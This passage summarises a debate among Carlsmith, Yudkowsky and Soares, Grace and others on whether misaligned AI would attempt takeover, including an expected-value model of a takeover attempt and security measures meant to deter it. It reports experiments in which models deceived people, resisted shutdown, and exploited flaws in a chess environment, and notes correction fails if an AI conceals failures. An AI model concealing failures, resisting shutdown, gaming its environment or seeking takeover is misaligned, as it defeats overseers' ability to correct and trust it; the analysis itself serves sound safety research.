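Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI would have almost nothing to lose by attempting a takeover. Suppose that, compared with following its instructions, an AI would gain 10 points from a successful takeover and lose 100 from a failed one. It would then have a reason to try only if its chance of success exceeded about 91%. Security measures that keep the chance below that level could prevent the attempt without changing what the AI wants. These measures become less useful as the AI becomes more capable, and the AI may not dislike failure as much as this example assumes.

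People could also correct an AI's objective over time, as developers do when they retrain a reward model. *Edge instantiation* warns that early failures may be mild and easy to patch, which could convince developers that they had solved the problem. Correction would not work if the AI concealed its failures or if the first serious failure were irreversible.

### Where the two sides part

Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that training is imperfect, and largely agrees with them about what extreme optimization of imperfect values would do. They disagree mainly about the second premise, when we read it as a claim about what an AI will do as well as what it can do. They dispute whether an AI that behaves well when it can't do serious harm will also refuse extreme options when it can. Grace disagrees with Yudkowsky at an earlier step in the argument, about whether small errors in values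 are catastrophic at all.

In 2025 Carlsmith took some comfort from tests of how AI behaves in unfamiliar situations, because fairly simple training had produced good behaviour on many new inputs. Models had also deceived people and resisted shutdown in experiments, but mostly for reasons people could understand, such as completing a task. Carlsmith complains that pessimists often count the failures as evidence and ignore the successes.

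Maier and colleagues cite a less comforting experiment, in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in a chess program's environment once they judged that they could not win by legal moves. This shows that capable models can use methods nobody intended, but not that they seek extreme states of the world. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that many reasons for feeling good about current language models apply less and less over time, though he considers the problem less intractable than Yudkowsky does.

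Experiments with reward models show that strong optimization can ruin a learned proxy, but those systems had no real chance to escape correction. A safe experiment can't give an AI a real chance to take over the world, so researchers have to extrapolate from milder tests. Carlsmith recommends training AI systems on one range of situations and measuring how they behave in others, to learn when good behaviour carries over. The analogies with sucralose, hunger, noses and smiling faces can suggest what to test, but they can't replace the measurements.

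*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares's book proves less than it claims, though the reviewer agrees with about half of what they say. Even so, Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs to turn down power when they are smarter than people and have strange motives. If developers have to do this with early systems, Carlsmith wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.
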